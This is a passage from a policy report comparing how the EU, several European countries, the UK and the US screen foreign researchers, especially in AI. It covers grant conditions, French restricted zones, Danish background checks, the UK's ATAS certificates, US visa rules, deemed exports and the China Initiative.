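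The Commission and the member states are also assessing the security risks of AI and three other technologies. According to the Commission, the assessments have helped identify the most sensitive parts of each field, although the Monitor does not name them. A published list of the sensitive parts of AI could help universities separate them from the rest of the field, a problem that TNO could not solve for the Dutch government.

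### Conditions on Horizon Europe grants

EU recommendations are not binding on universities, but those that take EU grants must accept the conditions attached. The rules of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme for 2021 to 2027, provide for security checks on projects (Article 20) and allow the Commission to limit who can take part (Article 22).

Under Article 20, all applicants fill in a table of security issues. If the call concerns a sensitic topic, they must also describe any classified information they expect to produce and the security staff they will need. Officials screen proposals during or soon after the scientific evaluation. The Commission's home affairs department and a group of national security experts can then examine a proposal further. Their requirements can become part of the grant agreement, and the Commission can check compliance during the project or after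 it ends.

When a call covers work that affects the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security, Article 22(5) lets the Commission admit only organisations established in member states and selected other countries. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also exclude a company established in one of those countries if a country outside the group controls it.

Article 22(6) allows further criteria, and the Commission has used it to exclude Chinese entities from innovation actions, which are grants for work close to application, such as building and testing prototypes. The Commission cites concern about unwanted transfer of intellectual property and stalled talks with China on a plan for scientific cooperation. The first reason is about security, but the second is more diplomatic and fits poorly with the Commission's advice to others to be country-agnostic.

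The exclusion applies to all technologies, so it covers an AI prototype as well as a new battery. The Commission can also restrict research and innovation actions, a separate type of grant that funds earlier-stage work. The work programmes, such as the one for 2026–27, give the details, which can vary from call to call. In December 2025 the Commission announced that it would generally try to keep high-risk entities out of EU-funded work on critical technologies, which include AI.

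### Organisations and their employees

Suppose a consortium applies for an innovation action to test an AI system that controls factory robots. The partners are a Dutch university, a university in Shanghai and a German robotics company with a Chinese owner. The Dutch university also wants to hire a Chinese postdoc who has just finished a doctorate in Shanghai.

The university in Shanghai cannot take part. The German company is established in the EU, so its eligibility depends on whether the call also restricts foreign-controlled companies. The postdoc can work on the project because Article 22 applies to the organisations taking part, and the postdoc's employer is Dutch. The Dutch university may screen the postdoc under its own policy, but Article 22 does not require it to.

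Article 20 can affect individual employees more directly. If the security review finds that the project will produce sensitive information, the grant agreement may require the university to restrict access to that information, which could exclude some of its own staff. Research funders can also require universities to disclose project staff's ties outside the EU.

Even so, the eligibility rules do little to stop people from taking know-how with them. The university in Shanghai is excluded, but its former PhD candidate could spend three years working on the same robots in the Netherlands and then return. The rules work better against a partner that wants rights to the results or access to a prototype.

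The EU's funding conditions apply only to EU money. The European Commission illustrates this with a hypothetical quantum project involving an institute with close military ties. Horizon Europe and a national funder both reject the project, but the researcher can still accept the foreign partner's offer to fund it in full. Unless export-control or sanctions law forbids the work, only the researcher's own institution is likely to stop it.

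### The programme for 2028 to 2034

In July 2025, the European Commission proposed a European Competitiveness Fund and a successor to Horizon Europe, which would keep the same name and start on 1 January 2028. Both proposals would allow the Commission to restrict who takes part, where the work happens, and who can receive or use the results. It could apply these restrictions to a whole programme, a single call or one project.

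Rules on access to results could affect AI groups that normally publish their code and models, because a grant that restricted access to a model would make it difficult to release that model publicly. The Commission says it would use such measures only where necessary and in proportion to the risk, but whether it does will depend on the individual calls for proposals.

The European University Association sees dual-use research as complicating the next programme. If more civilian AI groups take on work with military uses, they will have more to protect and more reason to screen the people they hire.

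The Council and the European Parliament are still negotiating the proposals, and the budget is not settled. The Commission asked for about €175 billion for research, nearly double the current amount, while the latest proposal from the president of the European Council, António Costa, was about €160 billion, according to News.at's *EU will mehr ausländische Talente anlocken* (2026). With a larger budget, the conditions would apply to more projects, and universities would lose more by forgoing the funding.

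### The European Research Area Act

The EU may also adopt binding rules that do not depend on grants. In October 2025 the research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, promised to include research security in a new law, the European Research Area Act. The European Commission's *Commission announces new measures to strengthen research security* (2025) called this the first pledge to embed research security in law.

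The Commission published its proposal for a regulation, which would apply directly in every member state, on 2 December 2026. The Parliament and the Council now have to consider the proposal and can change the text.

News.at describes plans in the proposal to recognise foreign degrees more easily and bring researchers to Europe faster. EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal*, a response from an alliance of research institutes, mentions safeguards for research freedom and multiannual national research plans. Neither of these early accounts mentions research security, so they do not show how far the proposal fulfils Zaharieva's promise.

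The ERA Act's provisions on research freedom could affect screening. According to *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom* (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026), public authorities could restrict the autonomy of institutions only when necessary in the public interest. A government that wanted a say in whom an AI lab hires would presumably argue that national security meets this condition, but it might then have to show why universities could not do the screening themselves.

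## How other European countries screen researchers

The Dutch government has struggled to decide which labs should need state approval for new staff, and who could make that decision. Since 2012, France has placed labs in restricted zones (*zones à régime restrictif*), where people need authorisation to work. In Denmark, Germany and Switzerland, it is mainly the universities that choose which researchers to take on, while Norway relies on licences for sharing particular knowledge.

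### How a French lab becomes a restricted zone

The French government's *Instruction interministérielle relative à la mise en œuvre du dispositif de protection* (2025) explains how ministries select the labs. The ministry responsible for a lab scores it from 0 to 3 on each of four risks:

- harm to France's economic and scientific competitiveness
- a stronger foreign military or a weaker French one
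- the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and missiles
- terrorism

If the total is above zero, the lab becomes a "protected unit". It must then keep a register of visitors, have permanent staff supervise its interns and show the ministry any plans for international cooperation. The ministry can also create a restricted zone covering all or part of the lab, but no particular score makes a zone compulsory.

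For university labs, the French research ministry relies on a panel of scientists and security specialists, who assess a batch of labs each year. They read a questionnaire that each lab fills in about itself and, where necessary, discuss the score with its director. The Dutch education minister says she cannot currently organise this combination of scientific and security expertise. The French panel has a somewhat easier task because it judges whole labs instead of individual projects.

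France has no general exemption for basic research. Excellent research, "including basic research", is one of the grounds for putting a field on the national list of protected sectors, and work that is excellent or strategically important gets the highest risk scores. A PhD candidate in learning theory, who would normally have been exempt under the Dutch bill, would need approval in France to work in a restricted zone.

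### Getting into a zone

Anyone who wants to work in a zone, including French citizens, needs authorisation. The candidate fills in a form, the university forwards it to the ministry, and a senior security official there gives an opinion. The university must refuse access if the opinion is unfavourable, and may refuse even if it is favourable. It cannot sign an employment contract for work in the zone until it has authorised access. Each authorisation lasts at most five years.

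The French government defines access more clearly than the Dutch bill did, and its definition includes logging in to the zone's network from outside. A researcher abroad who runs experiments on a supercomputer in the zone therefore needs the same approval as someone who works there in person. People who already worked in a lab when it became a zone can stay while the ministry examines their files.

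The ministry has two months to respond, and if it doesn't, that counts as an unfavourable opinion. Suppose a French university wants to hire a Chinese graduate for a PhD on medical images, in a lab that is a restricted zone. The ministry receives the complete file on 8 March. If it has not answered by 8 May, the university has to turn the candidate down, even if nobody has found a problem.

Most decisions have come sooner. In 2018 the average wait was 34 days for foreigners and 16 for French citizens, according to Le Snesup (2025), the magazine of a French academics' union. Waiting times may have changed since January 2025, when a reform took effect that the French government's *Décret no 2024-430 du 14 mai 2024* (2024) describes as simplifying and clarifying the procedure.

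The ministry can also approve someone on conditions, such as a shorter stay or no access to certain equipment, and it can suggest a less sensitive topic. The Dutch *Wet screening kennisveiligheid* allowed only an objection or no objection. A condition could let the medical-imaging candidate work on hospital scans instead of being rejected.

Rejected candidates have two months to appeal to the university, the ministry or an administrative court. But the university does not have to give reasons, and if there was a security investigation, the university itself learns only the investigators' conclusion. Candidates may have to go to court without knowing why they were rejected. In 2019 a parliamentary office recommended an internal appeal against decisions about creating and running zones. According to Le Snesup, the recommendation had no effect.

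### The dispute over computer science labs

In 2024, France had 931 restricted zones across 66 institutions, including 201 created in 2023. Le Snesup reports that another 150 to 200 were waiting for approval. It also mentions refused appointments and cancelled competitions for lectureships, but does not say how many. The zone counts show how fast the system has grown, but they don't measure how often it excludes people.

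Computer scientists object mainly to the economic risk on the list. In its *Motion relative aux Zones à Régime Restrictif (ZRR)* (2026), the computer science section of the national universities council (CNU section 27) argues that "economic interests of the nation" covers most of the field. It adds that the rules were clearly designed for very sensitive sectors and that the delays discourage the best foreign candidates from applying. The section adopted the motion by 53 votes to none, with three abstentions.

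Its reading of the economic risk seems right. A score of 1 means only that someone might take the work and that the harm would be limited, which is true of almost any competent AI lab. That score is enough to make the lab a protected unit, but it does not require the ministry to put the whole lab in a zone. The main dispute is whether it should.

In April 2026 Bénard, Bourouaha and other members of parliament proposed *Amendement n° 636*, which asked the government for a report on the zones. They cited a trade union's statement that Inria, the national computer science institute, planned to classify all its research centres that year, and said the number of classified labs was growing by about 20% a year. The National Assembly rejected the amendment.

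A zone that covers a whole lab has the same drawback as a large unit under the Dutch bill, because people with harmless projects also need approval. Grenoble's computer science laboratory is now such a zone. According to *Aux IArmes citoyens !*, a hostile account from inside the lab, signs threatening prosecution appeared overnight on all the office doors.

CNU section 27 also says that the zones bar students from labs. The official rules are less strict, and treat students up to master's level who attend ordinary classes in a zone as visitors, who need the institution's permission but not the ministry's opinion. A student with a question about an exam therefore cannot visit a lecturer's office in a zone without permission.

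### A new French rule for people who leave

A French law of August 2026 addresses where people take their knowledge after they leave, which checks at hiring cannot do. From 1 January 2027, *Loi n° 2026-791* (2026) will require some staff of restricted zones to declare paid work in a protected field for a foreign state, company or organisation. The duty lasts for five years after they leave. The minister can forbid the job if there is a serious risk that they will disclose dangerous know-how, and anyone who ignores the rule risks three years in prison and a fine of €45,000.

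The law covers only zones that guard against terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, and only experienced people with critical knowledge, so it will presumably not affect most AI researchers. The law also exempts work for most employers based in the EU and the European Free Trade Association, which includes Norway and Switzerland.

The law exempts people on doctoral and postdoctoral contracts, who are the researchers most likely to leave because their contracts are temporary. The exemption spares young scientists a serious restriction on their careers, but France still relies on screening at entry for most of those who might take know-how abroad.

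The same law gives the higher-education minister three months instead of one to object to an international cooperation agreement. While the law was still a bill, the advisory council for higher education rejected its articles on researchers by 53 votes to 6, with five abstentions (Le Snesup, 2026). The union considered the planned lists of researchers a threat to academic freedom. The government kept the lists. Employers name the staff they think are covered, and the minister decides.

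### Danish universities and the three countries

The Danish Security and Intelligence Service (PET) tells Danish universities which countries are of concern, but no ministry approves the universities' candidates. Aarhus University's *Security in international research and innovation collaboration (URIS guidelines)* takes its list of high-threat countries directly from PET's threat assessment. In November 2024 these were China, Iran and Russia. The other Danish universities generally take their lists from PET too.

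This is a sharp change from 2008, when Denmark signed a partnership with China that was meant to help Danish universities recruit talented Chinese researchers. CEIAS's *Denmark* (2026) finds broad agreement among university leaders, experts and politicians that the earlier approach was naive.

The most detailed procedure is the University of Copenhagen's *Procedures for security screenings at UCPH* (2025). A full check requires both a close connection to one of the three countries and access to critical research. A connection means one of the following:

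- a stay of at least six months
- funding from the country
- substantial joint publications with researchers there

The definition of a connection does not mention citizenship, so it includes a Danish researcher who spent a year in Beijing but may exclude a Chinese citizen who grew up in Copenhagen. In practice it will cover nearly everyone who applies from China, Iran or Russia, because they have lived there. Aarhus was more open about screening by country. According to Research Professional News' *Danish universities to conduct background checks on certain foreign applicants*, it decided to screen all applicants from these three countries for PhD and postdoc positions in the technical and natural sciences.

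The University of Copenhagen counts AI as a critical area because it is on the EU's list of ten critical technologies. Within that area, research is critical only if it involves confidential information, a huge dataset, or knowledge that could harm security interests or be used to manipulate or destroy systems. A proof about learning algorithms would probably not qualify, but a good deal of ordinary machine learning involves "a huge dataset". If the department is in doubt, it has to send the file on.

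The department first looks at the applications for a vacancy, then sends the files of people it wants to interview to the university's security unit. The unit searches open sources and aims to respond within seven days. It regularly finds information missing from a CV. The head of department makes the final decision, and the procedure does not mention an appeal or a duty to explain a rejection to the candidate.

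A head of department who goes against negative advice must justify this to the dean, while following the advice requires no justification. This is understandable as a safeguard, but it makes rejection the easier choice in doubtful cases.

The university announced stricter vetting in August 2025, citing a growing espionage threat to Western research, as Euronews (2025) reported.

### How often Aarhus says no

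Aarhus has rejected 89 people after background checks, just over nine per cent of those it screened, according to Omnibus, the university's newspaper. In an earlier one-year pilot with PET, the checks removed between 5 and 10 per cent of applicants. Fisayo-Bambi (2025) counted 24 rejections there in 2025 by July.

This rate is more useful than any the Dutch figures provide, because both numbers count people and everyone in the total had a tie to a high-risk country. It is therefore not comparable with the 0.7% in the Dutch sanctions scheme.

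Most applicants for a PhD position are unsuccessful anyway, so the nine per cent figure does not mean that 89 people lost a job they would otherwise have had. The effect depends on how early the university checks applicants. A rejection at Copenhagen is more likely to deprive someone of a position, because the security unit there sees only people the department wants to interview. The Aarhus figures also do not separate AI from other fields.

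Danish universities have tried to avoid large differences in how they screen researchers. Omnibus reports that Aarhus uses a screening tool it developed with other universities. But a shared tool cannot determine how much risk a department should accept.

### Germany's reliance on its universities

German universities have even more freedom. The constitution protects academic freedom, the 16 federal states are responsible for universities, and no federal ministry approves researchers as the French ministries do. Each university decides for itself whether to ask about a candidate's military ties, so two universities in the same city can have different rules.

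The German state is involved mainly through export control. The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) issues licences and publishes guidance for academics, including on technical assistance. The German Academic Exchange Service also advises universities on foreign partners. For most AI projects, the state makes no export control decision about the individual researcher, because machine learning as such is not on the EU control list. Researchers from outside the EU may still face a security check when they apply for a visa, but the consulate knows little about what they would learn in a particular lab.

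Many German universities also have ethics committees for security-relevant research. They consider whether a project's results could cause serious harm, regardless of who carries it out. For an AI project on finding software vulnerabilities, that may be a better question than where the postdoc studied. It does not help a university assess a candidate from a military academy who would work on a harmless topic.

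Public employers in Germany have to select on merit, so rejected candidates have grounds to sue. As in the Netherlands, they first need to find out that they were rejected for security reasons.

### Chinese scholarships in Germany and the Nordic countries

Danish universities decided together in spring 2023 to stop receiving researchers and PhD students funded by the China Scholarship Council. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), the decision also applies to visitors who are not enrolled there. Because the decision was joint, someone turned away in Copenhagen cannot use the same scholarship in Aarhus.

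In Germany, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg decided on its own in June 2023 to stop accepting people whose only funding was a China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholarship. It was concerned about espionage, and it thought the scholarship contracts, which require loyalty to the Chinese state, prevented holders from fully exercising their academic freedom. Around the same time, several Swedish universities ended or paused their cooperation with the CSC after press reports that students' relatives in China had to act as guarantors.

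The loyalty contracts are a weaker reason for a ban than espionage, because they put the student under pressure. A university salary would remove the need for the contract and keep the researcher, although it would cost the department money. Erlangen's rule allows this because it applies to people with no other funding.

### ETH Zurich's criteria and Norway's licences

ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university with a large AI community, published its screening criteria in autumn 2024, which was unusual. The university looks at where applicants come from, where they studied, who funds them and which subject they want to study. ETH said it needed the checks to comply with Swiss export-control and sanctions law.

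Chinese students and others protested that the criteria were discriminatory, and ETH responded that it did not exclude any nationality as such. The objection to using origin was reasonable, because origin adds little to the assessment of an individual once the university knows the person's education and funding. But critics could raise it only because ETH had published the criteria. A university that applies the same criteria without publishing them avoids the protest, but its applicants cannot tell whether it is worth applying.

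Norway treats researcher screening as a matter of export control. In 2022 its foreign ministry proposed requiring a licence to share sensitive knowledge with foreign nationals, including through teaching and research inside Norway. A new directorate, DEKSA, took over export licensing in January 2025. EU export-control law, by contrast, does not generally treat hiring a foreign researcher as an export.

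In Norway, whether a researcher needs a licence depends on the knowledge involved as well as the person. An Iranian engineer might need one for a project on missile guidance but not for one on translation software. Norway's dual-use list follows the EU's, so much AI research falls outside it. The licensing authority can assess only the projects submitted to it, so universities must first recognise which AI projects the list does cover.

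### State approval, licensing and university discretion

Researchers need state approval to work in French restricted zones. The ministry can use intelligence that universities lack, treat similar candidates alike and overrule a university that badly wants a particular researcher. Candidates can go to court. But they may wait two months and get no explanation, and the system covers many people whose own work is harmless. Because the default is refusal, candidates can also be turned down when the ministry is slow.

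Licensing, as in Norway and in German export control, is more precise because it focuses on knowledge listed as dangerous and does not restrict theorists. This precision is less useful in AI, where the lists contain few methods and a project can change direction after the licence is granted. For example, a PhD candidate hired to improve image recognition may be working on drone footage two years later.

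Universities make the screening decisions themselves in Denmark, at ETH Zurich and in most German hiring. This is the fastest approach, at least if Copenhagen meets its seven-day target, and the people who decide can ask a colleague what the project involves. But they usually have only public information about the candidate, and the candidate has the least protection against a mistake.

Discretion probably suits most AI research best, because the risk depends heavily on the project. State approval makes more sense for the few groups that handle military data or unpublished defence software, where a wrong decision could do serious damage and the ministry would have few enough applications to answer on time. France's rules already allow this, since a restricted zone can be as small as one room.

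## How the United Kingdom and the United States screen researchers

In the United Kingdom, a government office decides whether many foreign researchers may start work, much as a French ministry does for restricted zones. The British government selects people by academic subject and nationality, so it does not have to identify sensitive labs first. The United States has no single scheme. A researcher there may face a visa check, an export-control check and a funding agency's review, each under a different law.

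### Who needs an ATAS certificate

The United Kingdom screens students and researchers through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), which the foreign ministry started in November 2007 to stop students from acquiring knowledge that could help build weapons of mass destruction. In October 2020 the scheme expanded to cover advanced conventional military technology (UK Government, 2021). Since 21 May 2021 it has also required certificates from employed and visiting researchers, according to the University of Nottingham's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

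The UK Government's *Immigration Rules Appendix ATAS* covers research degrees and research jobs in 43 subjects, including artificial intelligence, computer science, software engineering and mathematics. Basic research is not exempt, so PhD candidates need a certificate whether they prove theorems about learning algorithms or program drones. Astronomers and ecologists need one too. For taught master's degrees, the appendix covers only seven subjects, in physics, engineering and materials. A Chinese student can therefore take a taught master's in machine learning without a certificate, but needs one to stay for a PhD.

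Citizens of 38 countries are exempt from the UK's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS): the EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Applicants from China and Iran need a certificate, but so do applicants from India, Brazil and Ukraine. In an answer recorded by the UK Parliament (2023), the foreign ministry called ATAS "country-agnostic", which is hard to reconcile with a list of exempt countries. It may have meant that officials treat all applicants alike.

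Choosing whom to screen by passport leaves gaps. A Canadian with a master's from a Chinese military university does not need a certificate, and neither does a dual Chinese-Canadian citizen whose visa is linked to their Canadian passport.

According to the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's guidance, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, the scheme applies only to employers that also hold a licence to sponsor foreign students, which are mostly universities. A private AI company in London can normally hire a Chinese researcher without a certificate, even if its models are far more advanced than anything in a university lab. The Dutch bill had the same weakness.

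Researchers on a Global Talent visa, which is for people with a strong record in their field, do not need a certificate for a research job. This makes established AI researchers easier to recruit, but they may also be better placed than new PhD candidates to pass on valuable know-how.

### What the applicant has to submit

The application is free and online. Applicants list their previous studies, jobs and publications, explain any gaps in their employment and say who is paying for their stay. They name two referees, ideally people they have known for more than three years, and normally one is from their home country and one is an academic. The university supplies the subject code and agrees a description of the research. Applicants also write a personal statement about why they chose the topic and what they want to do later.

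The FCDO checks these answers against academic and official records. It refuses applications with false, misleading or incomplete information, and treats unexplained inconsistencies as false information. Applicants may use AI tools to make their text clearer, but not to invent details about their qualifications or research.

The Chinese candidate for a PhD on medical images, whose master's is from a university that also does military research, would need a certificate to study at a British university, whether or not the research group had any sensitive projects. The FCDO can consider both the master's degree and the planned research, so it could reasonably approve work on hospital scans. If the FCDO is slow to decide, the candidate is not automatically refused, as would happen in France, but cannot start until the certificate is granted.

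A student needs a new certificate if the content of the project or the primary supervisor changes, and an employed researcher needs one if the scope of the research or the job title changes. These rules partly deal with AI projects that change direction after approval, but they depend on the university or the researcher noticing that a change is large enough to matter. Read strictly, they would require a new application for many ordinary changes to a PhD project.

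Visiting academics need a certificate before they start research, even for a short stay. Dutch universities have no comparable check for visitors they do not employ.

### Stated and actual waiting times

The FCDO tells applicants to expect a wait of at least 30 working days (six weeks) and offers no fast track. But Elmore (2025), in a written answer to parliament titled *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, reported that 98% of applications were processed within 30 working days. Of the 33,945 applications the FCDO received between 1 January and 13 November 2025, 670 took longer.

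The true share of late decisions is probably a little higher than the share calculated from these two numbers, because applications from late October could not yet have been late by 13 November but still count in the total. Even so, the great majority of applicants seem to get an answer on time.

In a January 2026 debate, published as the UK Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, the MP Wendy Chamberlain described waits of up to six months at the University of St Andrews, where a tenth of ATAS students had their start dates affected. She also passed on reports from the Russell Group, an association of research universities, that slow approval had led researchers to go to other countries and companies to pull out of joint projects.

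Both accounts can be right. An applicant can miss the start of term even if the FCDO meets its target, because the certificate is only one step and, for many visas, applicants need it before they can apply. Delays may also be concentrated among people with complicated backgrounds, who could include many of the AI applicants from China and Iran, and the national average would not show this.

Chamberlain complained partly that nobody could find out what was happening to applications. Universities, applicants and MPs all use the same email address, and when her office rang the foreign ministry's helpline, the person who answered did not know what ATAS was. One of her constituents, a Syrian academic, missed his father's funeral because leaving the country would have meant restarting his visa and ATAS applications. The minister replied that officials had expedited his case once they knew about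 it and finished it in about 14 days. Applicants have no official way to ask for a case to be expedited.

The government said it was working to sort applications faster, add staff for complex cases and improve computer systems, but it did not offer a stronger guarantee on processing times. In another written answer, *Academic Technology Approval Scheme*, Doughty (2026) said a new service standard was unnecessary.

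### How many people the UK refuses

The UK government publishes the number of refusals in its yearly reports on export controls. The figures below come from the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2022*, the *UK Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2023* and the *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The percentages are refusals as a share of approvals and refusals combined.

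| Year | Approved | Refused | Refusal rate | Rate for students | Rate for researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31,000 | 1,400 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| 2023 | 32,845 | 1,683 | 4.9% | 4.3% | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 28,370 | 1,343 | 4.5% | 4.0% | 7.3% |

For 2024, an FCDO spokesperson gave a refusal rate of about 3% in Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026). This figure may be lower because it is a share of all applications, including those that were withdrawn or still open, rather than because the ministry became more lenient that year. Counting all applications lowers the rate because they outnumber decisions. In 2025 the ministry made 29,713 decisions, but it had already received 33,945 applications by mid-November.

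Researchers are refused almost twice as often as students. The yearly reports do not explain the difference, but it may be because researchers work closer to military applications, or because they have longer careers in which officials can find a worrying affiliation.

Some refusals are unrelated to any security threat, because the ministry also refuses applicants who omit information or whose information it cannot confirm. But the totals exclude anyone who chose another country to avoid the wait, and they do not separate AI from other subjects. The foreign ministry withheld a breakdown of refused applications on national security grounds, and the Information Rights Tribunal dismissed an appeal by someone who wanted it. Nobody outside government can therefore calculate a refusal rate for Chinese machine-learning researchers.

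The minister in the 2026 debate said applications had grown from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in the most recent year. In a letter, the ministry, then called the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, counted 19,300 for 2017, so the growth was somewhat smaller than the minister suggested. Much of it presumably came from extending the scheme to researchers and conventional military technology.

The British government made almost four times as many screening decisions in 2025 as the 8,000 a year expected under the Dutch bill, and it made most of them within six weeks. The published figures do not show how well it judges applicants.

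### Refusal without a full appeal

A refused applicant can request an appeal by emailing the ATAS team, which made the decision. The FCDO guidance does not provide for an independent tribunal, a deadline for the answer or a right to know the reasons. An applicant could seek judicial review, but the court would consider whether the decision was lawful, not whether the applicant is a risk. Few PhD candidates abroad are likely to pay for this. The Dutch bill would have given applicants a better remedy, an appeal to an independent court.

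A refused applicant must wait 90 days before reapplying for the same course or research at the same university, but can apply immediately to another university or for a different subject at the same one. This helps people who were refused because of a particular project. It also gives a determined applicant several chances, although the ministry reviews earlier applications.

### British rules on deals and exports

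The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets the British government examine and block purchases of companies and of assets, including intellectual property. AI is one of 17 sectors in which buyers must notify the government before they take over a company. Universities do not have to notify the government when they license a technology, but it can still intervene. In July 2022 it stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing, the first deal it blocked under the act.

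Such interventions are rare. The government received 906 notifications in the year to March 2024 and called in 41 deals for closer examination, according to A&O Shearman's *U.K. National Security and Investment Act*. The act does not apply to hiring a researcher, and it matters to an AI group mainly when a company wants to buy the group's spin-out or license its software.

British export-control law is clearer than EU law about military use in China. In 2022 the government added China to the list of embargoed destinations for its military end-use control, which can require a licence even for unlisted items. A British university that sends an ordinary image-recognition model to a Chinese military institute may therefore need a licence. It is open to dispute whether the similar EU clause applies.

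The security services also publish guidance for universities, called Trusted Research, on how to assess partners and protect data. Since 2021 the Research Collaboration Advice Team, a government unit, has answered universities' questions about particular collaborations, much as the Dutch Contact Point does. Neither replaces ATAS, and a university can still turn down a candidate who has a certificate from the FCDO.

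### American visa checks and Proclamation 10043

In the United States, the first check usually takes place at a consulate. PhD candidates need a student visa (F-1), while visiting scholars usually come on an exchange visa (J-1). Postdocs often have a J-1 or a skilled-worker visa (H-1B). A consular officer can refuse a visa if they have reason to believe the applicant would illegally export sensitive technology.

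When a visa applicant works on a sensitive subject, the US consular officer can ask Washington for a security review, known as Visas Mantis. An older public version of the government's list of such subjects included advanced computing, information security and robotics. The review has no binding deadline, so an AI researcher who goes home for a holiday and needs a new visa may have to wait there for weeks or months.

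An applicant for the student visa has to convince the visa officer that they intend to return home after their studies. A university security officer may regard the same plan as a warning sign, because the main security concern is that the person will take know-how back to a foreign government.

A stricter rule applies to some Chinese graduates. In May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which suspends the entry of certain Chinese citizens on F and J visas. It applies to people who have ever studied at, worked for or received money from a Chinese organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology and research to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates, US permanent residents and people whose field does not contribute to the policy are exempt. President Biden kept the proclamation in force.

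The government has not published a list of the organisations it means, so applicants and universities have to guess. Some cases are easy, such as the seven Chinese universities with long-standing ties to the defence industry. It has not published a full list of the fields it exempts as harmless either. AI applicants will usually have trouble claiming the exemption, because China has made AI part of the policy.

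Under the American rule, the medical-imaging candidate would probably be refused because of the master's degree, however harmless the project. A British official or a Dutch university could weigh the degree against the research, but an American officer has less room to do so after deciding that the rule covers the university and the field.

The State Department recorded almost 2,000 visa refusals under the proclamation in fiscal year 2021. Not all of these refusals necessarily meant a lost position, since some applicants may have applied twice or overcome the first refusal. The proclamation does not cover the H-1B visa, so a graduate kept out of a PhD programme could in principle come later to work for a company willing to sponsor them.

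### Deemed exports and the exclusion for fundamental research

US export-control law can restrict what colleagues share with a foreign researcher who is already in the country. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, which lawyers call a deemed export. If sending a technology to Iran requires a licence, so does explaining it to an Iranian postdoc in Michigan. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum.

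The Commerce Department issues most of these licences. An employer that sponsors someone for an H-1B visa must state on the petition whether the person will need one, so the university has to review the research before the new employee arrives.

Most academic AI work falls outside the rule because the main export regulations exclude technology and software that come from fundamental research and are meant for publication. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The principle goes back to a directive President Reagan signed in 1985.

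The American exclusion depends on whether researchers are free to publish, not on how far the work is from practical use. It also covers software, which the EU's exemption for basic research does not. A university group that develops a controller for rescue drones and plans to publish everything could therefore be exempt in Boston but need a licence in Delft for some of its exports.

The American exclusion covers results, but not everything that goes into the research. If a chip company gives an AI group confidential design files, the group may need a licence before a Chinese or Iranian member can open them. A group can lose the exclusion by signing a contract that lets a sponsor veto publication, though a short review to protect a patent is usually acceptable.

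This approach suits AI quite well because officials only have to decide whether the work is intended for the public domain, not which learning algorithm is dangerous. Its weakness is that it protects nothing before the results appear, so a visitor to an open group can still pick up know-how without a licence.

### Disclosure rules for federal grants

American funding agencies check researchers' foreign ties by requiring them to disclose those ties. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 (NSPM-33) required the agencies to set common rules. Senior researchers on a grant must list their positions and sources of support, including unpaid appointments abroad. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 added a ban on taking part in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs". These are programmes linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to other organisations of concern, that come with conditions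 such as secretly transferring know-how or hiding the contract.

The disclosure rules also apply to US citizens, who don't go through visa screening. A professor born in Ohio, for example, has to disclose a paid second post in Wuhan. Of the American screening measures, these rules are the closest to what the Council of the European Union recommends, because they are based on a researcher's ties rather than nationality.

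US Defense Department staff use a matrix to decide when a researcher's foreign ties require a plan to reduce the risk and when they rule out funding. Under 2024 White House guidelines, universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money need a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, training and export control.

The disclosure requirements fall mainly on project leaders. A PhD candidate in the same lab often does not have to file the forms, even one who writes most of the code. Disclosure also works only if people are honest or someone checks, and much of the American debate has been about what should happen to those who leave something out.

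### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. Prosecutors also used it against academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or appointments. The usual charges in these cases were fraud and false statements on grant applications, visa forms or tax returns, and most of the cases were not about stolen technology.

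The programme did poorly in court. Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was the first academic to go to trial. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. Feng "Franklin" Tao, a chemist in Kansas, was convicted on four counts, but a judge threw out three of them and an appeal court overturned the last in 2024.

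US prosecutors did win some cases. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a chemist at Harvard, of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme and of tax offences. Lieber had hidden a contract that paid a large salary, so the case supports the argument for disclosure rules. The conviction does not show that secrets reached China, because prosecutors did not have to prove that.

An analysis by MIT Technology Review in December 2021 found 148 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter had been convicted by then, but this was not a final conviction rate, because some of the others were still awaiting trial or were in China, out of reach of the courts.

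The Justice Department ended the China Initiative on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but he concluded that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception of bias. The department replaced the programme with a wider strategy against threats from several states and set a higher bar for prosecuting academics over paperwork. In September 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a similar programme, but the Senate did not take it up before that Congress ended.

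The United States let many people in and then threatened some of them with prison for incomplete forms, which may have frightened more researchers than visa refusals would have. Europe has had nothing comparable. Universities there reject applicants they consider too risky.

### American changes since 2025

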